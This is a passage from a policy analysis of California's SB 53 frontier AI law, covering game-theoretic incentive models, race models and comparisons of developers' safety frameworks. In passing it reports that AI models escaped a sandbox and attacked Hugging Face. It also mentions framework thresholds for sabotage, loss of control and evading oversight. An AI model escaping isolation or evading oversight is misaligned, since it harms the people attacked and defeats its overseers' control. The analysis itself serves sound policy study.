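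xAI brought the first important test in December 2025, when it sued Bonta over AB 2013, the California law on disclosing training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and asked the court to block it. Judge Bernal's ruling in March 2026 went against xAI, but it was preliminary, and training data is a more factual subject than catastrophic risk.

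Two decisions from 2024 would be more useful to a developer that challenged SB 53. The federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. Those assessments, like safety frameworks, contain a company's own judgments about risk.

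California would have good answers. Both of those laws concerned the expression that people see online, while a framework deals mainly with whether a product could help someone build a weapon or could itself attack a network without supervision. SB 53 also doesn't tell a developer what to conclude. A company that believes its model is harmless can say so, as long as the statement isn't misleading, and it can redact trade secrets. This freedom makes the law easier to defend in court, though it also makes it weak as a safety rule.

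Nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 itself. If one succeeded, a court might strike down the duty to publish a framework but leave the duty to write and follow one. The Attorney General could still enforce the developer's promises, but would first have to obtain the framework. Outsiders such as the Midas Project could no longer check the developer's conduct against it.

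A law that set a minimum standard would be less vulnerable to the argument that the state is forcing developers to publish their opinions. If California required every developer's safeguards to block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, it would mainly be regulating how a product works rather than what the company says about it. Developers might still object that a model's output is protected speech.

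## How the laws change incentives between competitors

When a safeguard delays a developer's release or annoys its customers, competitors without that safeguard gain an advantage. Supporters of the framework laws say the laws reduce the resulting pressure to skip safeguards, while critics expect them to reward the developer that promises the least.

### What supporters and critics expect

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it made the supporters' case that developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" without the law. It said the law would have them compete on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". In December 2025, when it published its framework for complying with the law, it added that developers could no longer "quietly" abandon their commitments as competition intensified.

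Anthropic warned about both safety and disclosure, but the level playing field it described covers only disclosure. A developer that can't drop a commitment quietly may still announce that it is dropping it.

Gallagher argues that "a system built on self-authored rules will converge on the weakest rules". She cites Hermle and Leicht, who reason that the investors and computing providers funding multibillion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. On their account, even a company founded out of concern for safety has to act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large developer from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

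Gallagher also cites Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who says that not prescribing standards is arguably a strength of the law because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. That is a good reason to let developers write the rules, but it doesn't address the worry that competition will make them write weak ones.

### A game with two developers

A small model helps to test these claims. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two equal developers each choose between strict and weak safety practice:

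- Strict practice costs a developer 2, through extra testing, later releases and safeguards that frustrate some customers.
- It also lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both companies, which is worth 1.5 to each of them.
- If only one developer is strict, it loses a further 2 in sales to its rival.

If both developers are strict, each gives up 2 and gains 1.5 from its own caution and 1.5 from its rival's, for a total of 1. If only one is strict, it gets 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5 and its rival gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The table lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

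| | Rival is strict | Rival is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is strict** | 1, 1 | −2.5, 3.5 |
| **Developer is weak** | 3.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer's payoff is 2.5 higher with weak safety practices than with strict ones, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore choose weak practices and get 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict.

Each developer also publishes a framework. A strict framework earns the developer 0.5 in reputation and a weak one earns nothing, because customers and politicians can read the document but can't see what happens inside the company. The law adds an expected penalty for breaking a framework, which is the chance that the state catches the developer multiplied by what the developer would lose if caught.

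The next table shows a developer's payoff when its rival's practice is weak. If the rival were strict, every figure would be 3.5 higher, so the developer's best choice would not change.

| Framework | Practice | No law | Expected penalty of 1 | Expected penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Strict | Weak | **0.5** | −0.5 | −9.5 |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | **0** | **0** |

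Without a law, both developers publish strict frameworks and ignore them. Once the expected penalty exceeds 0.5, they do better by publishing weak frameworks and following them, but their safety practices don't improve. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 makes no difference, because a developer can avoid any penalty by promising less.

On these numbers, the critics are right about safeguards. But the payoffs leave out a benefit of the law, which is that two weak frameworks give a legislature a clearer reason to act than two strict ones that nobody follows.

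Anthropic's claim about disclosure is also fairly well supported. Suppose that publishing test results lowers a developer's payoff by 0.3 because rivals learn from them. SB 53 requires a transparency report whatever the framework contains, so an expected penalty above 0.3 for withholding the report keeps both developers publishing. However, the report only has to summarize assessments made under the framework, so a developer that promises few tests may have little to report.

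The claim about quiet abandonment depends on how much reputation a developer loses by weakening its framework openly. In the game, a developer that switches to weak practice gains 2.5 and loses only 0.5 in reputation. That loss would have to be at least five times as large to deter the switch. Two months after making this claim, Anthropic openly dropped its own pledge to pause, so the prospect of publicity was not enough to prevent that decision.

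It is less certain that the real expected penalty exceeds the reputation reward. If one unit in the game is $100 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation is worth 0.01 units. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation also remains legally unclear. A developer that feared only the fine would publish a strict framework and break it. The critics' prediction therefore holds only if developers fear something larger, such as a long lawsuit or a public finding that they lied.

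### A larger reward for strict frameworks

Developers can escape the dilemma in one way if being strict improves their reputation by more than 2.5. If the gain is 3, a strict developer gets 0.5 against a weak rival, compared with 0 if it were weak, and 4 against a strict rival, compared with 3.5. But the gain has to depend on what the developer does. If publishing a strict framework is enough to get it, the expected penalty for breaking the framework must also exceed 2.5, or the developer will publish a strict framework and follow weak practices.

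Business customers could provide part of the reward for investing in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers companies that build products on an AI model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. The model's provider can therefore charge them more for a safer model. In the paper, competition between these companies generally raises the provider's investment in safety.

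This mechanism probably works better for everyday failures than for catastrophes. A bank would pay extra for a model that is less likely to leak its customers' records. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

The theory of voluntary disclosure suggests that readers could also create the reward by distrusting vague documents. Suppose five developers' safeguards block 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks, and no developer publishes its figure. Customers assume that each developer blocks the average, 70%. The two best developers then gain by revealing their figures. The average of the remaining three is 60%, so the developer at 70% reveals its figure too. The developer at 60% then does the same, and customers can work out that the one still silent is the worst. Economists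 call this unravelling.

Competition can push companies to disclose safety information voluntarily if customers assume the worst of those that don't, a process called unravelling. This requires customers to notice that information is missing, care about it and draw the right conclusion. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI suppliers can advertise favourable test results while under-reporting safety risks. Similarly, when nutrition labels were voluntary, sellers of good products disclosed and sellers of bad ones often didn't. Mandatory labels made the bad qualities visible and changed what people bought.

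SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't require figures, so a vague framework can have the same effect as publishing nothing. The law may even make vagueness harder to interpret, because a careful developer may now be vague only to limit its legal risk. Readers who know this can't conclude that a vague developer is careless, so the unravelling stops.

Two developers' safety frameworks may use different tests and thresholds for the same danger, so even a reader who wanted to reward the stricter developer might not be able to tell which one it was. Mandatory food labels, by contrast, use a common format, so shoppers can compare the sugar in two cereals.

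### Promises that depend on the rival

Each developer could also promise in its framework to follow strict practice as long as its rival makes the same promise and keeps it. If only one developer makes this promise, it doesn't have to be strict, and each gets 0. If both make it, both must be strict, and each gets 1.

The wording matters. If each developer promised only to be strict when the other was, both could stay weak indefinitely without breaking their word.

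Once both promises are in force, a developer gets 1 if it keeps its own promise and 3.5 if it secretly breaks it. The promises therefore hold only if the expected penalty for breaking them exceeds 2.5. An expected penalty of 2 leaves a developer that cheats with 1.5, which is still more than it would get by keeping its promise. An expected penalty of 3 leaves it with 0.5, so it does better by keeping its promise.

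*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a similar idea. Developers can choose whether to enter binding agreements to act safely, and their peers or an institution can punish those who break them. These agreements produced socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considered. Punishing all risk-taking, whether or not a developer had promised to avoid it, sometimes produced worse outcomes.

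That result favours a law under which the state enforces companies' voluntary promises. But SB 53 has no procedure for developers to make promises to each other. OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival is lax, but doesn't commit it to raising them when a rival is careful.

A developer would also have to trust its rival, because its payoff is −2.5 if it keeps a conditional promise while the rival secretly cheats. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will comply, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.4, so it does better by making no promise. It would have to be more than about 71% confident in the rival's compliance for the promise to be the better choice. Outside verification could therefore persuade developers to make stricter promises, as well as catch those who break them.

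### A strict minimum standard

The state could instead require all developers to meet a strict safety standard. Publishing a weak framework would then offer no protection, because the developer would have to meet the standard whatever it had promised.

A developer that breaks the standard while its rival complies gains 2.5, so both comply only if the expected penalty is greater than 2.5. If the state catches one violator in five, the penalty for those caught must be greater than 12.5.

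Both developers would be better off under a standard that worked. Each would get at least 1, compared with 0 under the framework law and 0.5 with no law. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule it wouldn't follow alone. Gallagher similarly says Anthropic's abandoned pledge failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone".

Ball's objection is stronger here, because regulators could choose the wrong standard. If they required a test that cost each developer 2, and each developer's test lowered the risk to both by only 0.8, both would end up with 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 = −0.4. Unlike a mistake in one developer's framework, a mistake in the standard would affect every company.

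### Pressures that the game leaves out

Real developers have other reasons to be careful. People harmed by a model can sue, and so can a state, as California did after the Hugging Face attack. Employees can resign or report their employer if they think it is reckless.

Together, these pressures can outweigh the 2.5 that a developer gains from weak practice, even if none does alone. Suppose that weak practice costs the developer 1 in expected lawsuits and 1.2 in lost staff, and that following a strict framework earns it 0.5. These add up to 2.7, so strict practice is the better choice.

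Most of this pressure existed before SB 53. The law adds protection for some employees who report dangers, and it requires developers to publish statements that a court can later compare with their conduct.

The game also has only one round, whereas developers release models repeatedly and can respond to each other. Suppose both start out strict, and each will switch to weak practice for good if the other does. A developer that switches first gains 2.5 in that round and then loses 1 in every later one. After three more rounds it is worse off, so a patient developer would stay strict. But the threat of retaliation deters switching only if each developer can see what the other is doing, so disclosure matters more than in the one-round game.

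### Published models of AI races

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a repeated race like this. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Whether the firms race at full speed or pace themselves depends on the size of that risk. Under pacing, the leader gets some distance ahead of safety and then pauses until safety or the other firm catches up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not, meaning that only under racing does neither firm gain by changing its own plan. Pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects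 of the other.

The two-developer game resembles the low-risk case. If each developer valued strict practice at more than 4 instead of 1.5, both would choose it without a law. In the intermediate case, a law could help by convincing each developer that the other will hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. SB 53 does little about this, because a developer doesn't have to publish a model's transparency report until it releases the model, and by then a rival would be too late to respond.

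Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint can achieve. Several labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the answer is

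Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing lab accepts the delay only if doing so cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Labs that chose a common pace to maximize their joint profits would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points. A racing lab requires a larger cut because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and because delaying makes a rival more likely to win the prize.

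In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs each spend half their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that slows them all down, it is 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. The result is still better than in the two-developer game, where one company's caution does not affect its rival's choice.

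Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any single figure.

In the main scenario, labs also use more of their computing power for research as competitors join: 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and the maximum of 95% with four. This assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

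Gan also finds that labs race faster when they all do more safety research, a side effect that matters for any safety standard. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. The framework laws don't limit speed either, unless a developer promises to pause.

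Competing AI developers that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. Gan suggests keeping agreements on safety and the pace of research separate from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A rule on speed imposed by the state would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

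The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. An analysis they had not planned in advance showed that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and that those who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. This result needs confirmation, and volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor substitute for companies. If developers behave the same way, news that a rival is careful might encourage restraint, but news that it has cut its safeguards might lead others to cut theirs.

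### Competitors outside the laws

A developer covered by the laws may compete with companies that aren't. This matters little while the covered developer can choose how much to promise, because it can publish a weak framework and operate as its rival does, so the law adds little beyond paperwork. Gaps in coverage do more damage as the duty gets stricter. In the game, if a strict minimum standard applied to only one of the two developers, that developer would get −2.5 and its rival 3.5.

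**Foreign developers.** SB 53 doesn't limit its definition of a frontier developer to American companies, so a Chinese company that had trained a large enough model and had enough revenue would qualify. Enforcing the law against foreign companies is difficult, though. California's Attorney General has some leverage over a company with offices or customers in the state, but very little over one that only posts its model's weights online.

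Legislators knew about this competition. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly committee listed the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, restraint would depend on each country being able to see the other's progress, and a state law that foreign companies can ignore does little to make that possible.

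Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Foreign rivals complicate this finding too, because they could read the same publications and Gan's model leaves them out.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53's thresholds, including one of $500 million in revenue, are meant to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it distinguished between large and small companies. The commentary *More on SB 53* calls the thresholds "politically understandable but logically inconsistent".

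Exempting small developers based on income is inconsistent, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. A small developer also has nearly the same incentives as it would without the law. It could publish a strict framework to impress customers and then ignore it without facing SB 53's fine for breaking a framework, though it could still be liable under other laws for deceiving customers.

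A company can also keep the exemption after it has grown large. Because only the previous year's revenue counts, a start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a framework until January 2028. By then it might have been competing with the largest developers for months.

**Models below the compute threshold.** Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialized ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The bill would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 dropped the cost requirement but kept the compute threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered some models below the threshold, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

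The European Union's AI Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and lets regulators consider other measures, such as how many businesses use a model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it acknowledged that the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models. The Assembly committee expected this problem to grow, because more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

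A developer could also stay below the compute threshold on purpose. If it trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26, it would use about 10% less computing power and probably lose little capability. If it had no larger model, it would not count as a frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or report incidents. It would save little under the present laws, but a strict minimum standard with the same threshold would give it a much stronger reason to stay below.

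## What developers have published under the laws

If the laws lead developers to promise less, the change should be visible in their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published at least one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document specifically for the law and kept their better-known safety policies as voluntary documents.

### Separate documents for the law

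Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and would describe best practice even where that differed from the law's requirements.

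OpenAI did the same on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company writes that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. It also uses the document as a public summary of the framework it needs under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

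A company has good reasons to keep two documents. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers much smaller disasters, so a policy aimed only at severe harm could leave out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property. A company can also use a voluntary policy to try out a rule before it is sure the rule works.

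But the arrangement also lets a developer choose which of its promises can lead to a fine, because it must comply only with the legal document.

Publishing two documents changes the two-developer game, in which a large enough penalty made it unprofitable to publish a strict framework and ignore it. A developer can now earn the reputation reward of 0.5 from a strict voluntary policy and avoid the penalty by publishing a weak framework under the law. It then has the same incentives as it had without the law, unless it falsely claims to be following the voluntary policy. The law therefore gives Anthropic and OpenAI less reason to follow their voluntary policies than the game suggested, though this doesn't show that either company ignores its policy.

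### Which of Anthropic's promises the law reaches

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes both of Anthropic's documents in detail. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table uses the institute's descriptions to compare the March 2026 compliance framework with version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026.

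| Subject | Compliance framework (binding) | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | The most extreme harm, such as threats to human existence |
| Cyberattacks | Two tiers of capability | No threshold |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Two tiers, for known and novel weapons | The same two thresholds, with a promise to maintain or improve existing protections for known weapons and apply protections at least as strong for novel ones |
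| Manipulation of people | Two tiers, still exploratory | No threshold |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Two tiers | Thresholds for sabotage and for automated research, with promises to monitor, test and report |
| Regular risk reports | None listed | Every three to six months, including how Anthropic decided whether to continue development |
| Outside review | Consultation with experts to identify risks | Outside reviews of risk reports and of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
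| Pause in development | None listed | Anthropic will consider one, depending on what competitors do |

Anthropic's binding compliance framework covers more kinds of harm than its voluntary policy, including cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold. The voluntary policy contains more promises about what Anthropic will do. If Anthropic stopped publishing its risk reports, the Attorney General could not fine it for breaking its compliance framework. He could try to fine it if it released a model without the safety argument that the framework requires for its cyber tier.

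Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. The Future of Life Institute describes it slightly more favourably, saying that each threshold requires a safety argument and the weapons tiers require mitigations. The accounts may differ partly because Anthropic updated the document in March. Neither Gallagher nor the institute suggests that the framework commits Anthropic to a particular level of protection, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon.

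Gallagher also claims that Anthropic designed the framework "to be easy to pass". That would explain its contents, but so would a straightforward attempt to cover what the statute requires.

### What OpenAI left out of its legal document

The second cyber tier in OpenAI's legal document repeats the main part of the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework also lists safeguards for a High model, including safeguards against misalignment, while in the legal document OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations".

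The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about that list, so critics could not make the same allegation under the new document. OpenAI also left out its promise to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level, and it left out the competitor clause. It no longer needs that clause for compliance, because the legal document has no fixed safeguards to lower.

If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding framework until May, the switch was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have needed to publish a justification.

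The new document still contains promises the state could enforce. OpenAI says it tests each covered model before deployment against performance levels set in advance. It also says it explains in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion might no longer hold. If OpenAI released a model without that written explanation, the Attorney General would have a straightforward case.

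The Attorney General would find it much harder to enforce OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model took control of 12 of 50 simulated networks and OpenAI's managers concluded, after a long discussion, that its safeguards made the risk acceptable, the Attorney General would have to show that they had skipped the assessment or didn't believe their own conclusion.

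OpenAI writes that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing traffic. This commits OpenAI to a security measure but doesn't promise that the measure will work. The models that attacked Hugging Face two months later had been running in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had done what the sentence describes, even though the isolation failed.

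OpenAI might also argue that its framework's risk assessments did not apply. It writes that they cover models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from any internal use, and mentions circumvention of oversight only as an example. The words "in some cases" therefore look narrower than the statute.

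### Five frameworks compared

The next table compares five developers' frameworks. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it uses each company's legal document. The entries for Anthropic, Meta and xAI rely mainly on the Future of Life Institute, which collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
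|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Measurable thresholds | Two tiers for each risk, in words | Three tiers for most risks, in words; no public test scores | Capability levels in words; no public test scores | Benchmark tests for cyberattacks and loss of control; no specific thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Numerical limits for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control |
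| Safeguards at each threshold | A safety argument for each tier | "Appropriate" measures, with no list for each tier | A recommended security level; Google chooses other safeguards case by case | Strategies for each kind of risk | A general list with no link to the thresholds |
| Promise not to deploy, or to pause | None listed; the voluntary policy promises to consider a pause | No deployment if OpenAI finds the remaining risk unacceptable; no promise to pause development | No external release of a model at a threshold until an internal body accepts the remaining risk; no explicit promise to pause | A weaker promise to pause than before | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark |
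| Outside assessment | Expert consultation; outside reviews are in the voluntary policy | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts | Outside experts "as needed" | Outside experts "where relevant" | Outside help with one benchmark; no audit body |
| Internal use | Some internal uses; Anthropic is developing a process for others | "In some cases" | High-risk uses, for misalignment and automated AI research | Part of the planning for each model | None listed |
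| Room for discretion | Anthropic judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | "Holistic judgment" | Google may take rivals' weaker safeguards into account | Only risks that meet four criteria count | No clear decision-maker |

xAI's framework has some of the clearest numbers, yet the institute's reviewers gave it the lowest grade of the five. They found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The honesty limit looks like an exception, since Gallagher describes it as a rule against deployment. After xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a result of 49%, just inside it. The limit may have made xAI train a more honest model, or xAI may have worked on the test score until the model passed. Either way, outsiders could check the number.

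A developer can narrow its duties before it sets any threshold by limiting which risks its framework covers. Meta's framework covers a risk only if the outcome is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A model that made an existing kind of cyberattack ten times cheaper might not meet the third condition, because criminals could already carry out the attack. SB 53 has no such condition for cyberattacks, although it excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form.

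Google DeepMind's rule on rivals' safeguards is broader than OpenAI's competitor clause. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release adds too much risk, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also accept a lower level of security if other developers apply the same level to similar models. OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce an adjustment and to stay more protective than its rival, but Google DeepMind's framework has neither condition.

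The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if two developers use it, each can cite the other's weak safeguards to justify its own, and neither has to improve first. The institute's reviewers made a similar criticism of "all the developers" and warned that such reasoning encourages a collective race to the bottom.

Google DeepMind recommends its highest level of security for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams. But it writes that the whole field must adopt that level, and considers the protection "of limited social utility" if only some companies apply it. A state that wanted this protection would therefore need every developer to adopt it.

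Four other companies in the index have no public framework: Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. All four have signed general safety commitments. Whether SB 53 requires more of them depends on how much computing power they used to train their models and on their corporate groups' revenue.

### Independent scores

The most detailed scoring dates from just before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Their 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

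Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve considerably by copying each other.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for the best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
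| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

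Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way to hold companies to account.

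Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company manages 18% of its risks, and a company with excellent practices and a short document would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding because it draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop.

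The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks again six months later, after SB 53 had taken effect. It gave evidence on nine companies to a panel of seven experts, who graded the companies from A to F in six areas. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without frameworks each received a D− or an F.

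The reviewers criticized several weaknesses that SaferAI's researchers had also found, including thresholds without numbers and a lack of independent oversight. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index. The panel also included the founder of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, the grades follow the order a reader of the documents might expect, with the most detailed framework at the top.

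The index can't show whether the law improved frameworks, because its overall grades also depend on matters such as military contracts and lawsuits over harm to users. The institute has also added two indicators and a new reviewer since its previous edition, in December 2025. That edition covered eight companies, and few of its grades were above a C, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. In the new edition, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs.

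A third comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers 12 policies but doesn't score them. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The comparison uses older versions of the policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, so it is more useful as a record of what developers promised voluntarily than as a test of the laws.

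### What changed after the law took effect

The table compares each developer's last major framework from before 1 January 2026 with its documents from 2026. It leaves out xAI because the latest version of xAI's framework in the institute's index is from August 2025.

| Developer | Stricter or broader | Weaker or vaguer | Newly disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A binding document that covers smaller disasters, cyberattacks and manipulation | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Regular risk reports |
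| OpenAI | A binding document that covers smaller disasters, manipulation and more kinds of loss of control | No safeguards for each tier and no promise to halt development in the binding document | How it responds to safety incidents, and which subsidiary is responsible for compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Lower thresholds for some risks, and stronger recommended security | An extra condition before it fully reassesses an updated model | A description of governance and more detail on risk management |
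| Meta | Provisions on loss of control | A weaker promise to pause | More detail on how it identifies and models threats |

Google DeepMind's changes are the easiest to compare because it revised the same document. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and version 3.1 followed in April 2026. The new version has two "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, one for weapons and one for models that might evade basic oversight. It also raises the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation models, to protect their weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

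These changes make the framework stricter on paper. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the update is an improvement overall but the new governance section is thin. The section is a single paragraph that describes Google DeepMind's internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive" but doesn't name the body that can block a release.

Another change gives the company more freedom to decide when new evaluations are needed. When Google updated Deep Think in February, its framework required them if an update brought meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Google DeepMind's April version requires them only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

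Critics could argue under the old wording that Deep Think's higher score on an abstract reasoning test was enough to require new evaluations. With the new wording, Google could accept that performance had improved but reply that solving abstract puzzles doesn't make a model better at building weapons. Google's list of changes doesn't include the second condition separately, though it includes "more detail on our risk management process".

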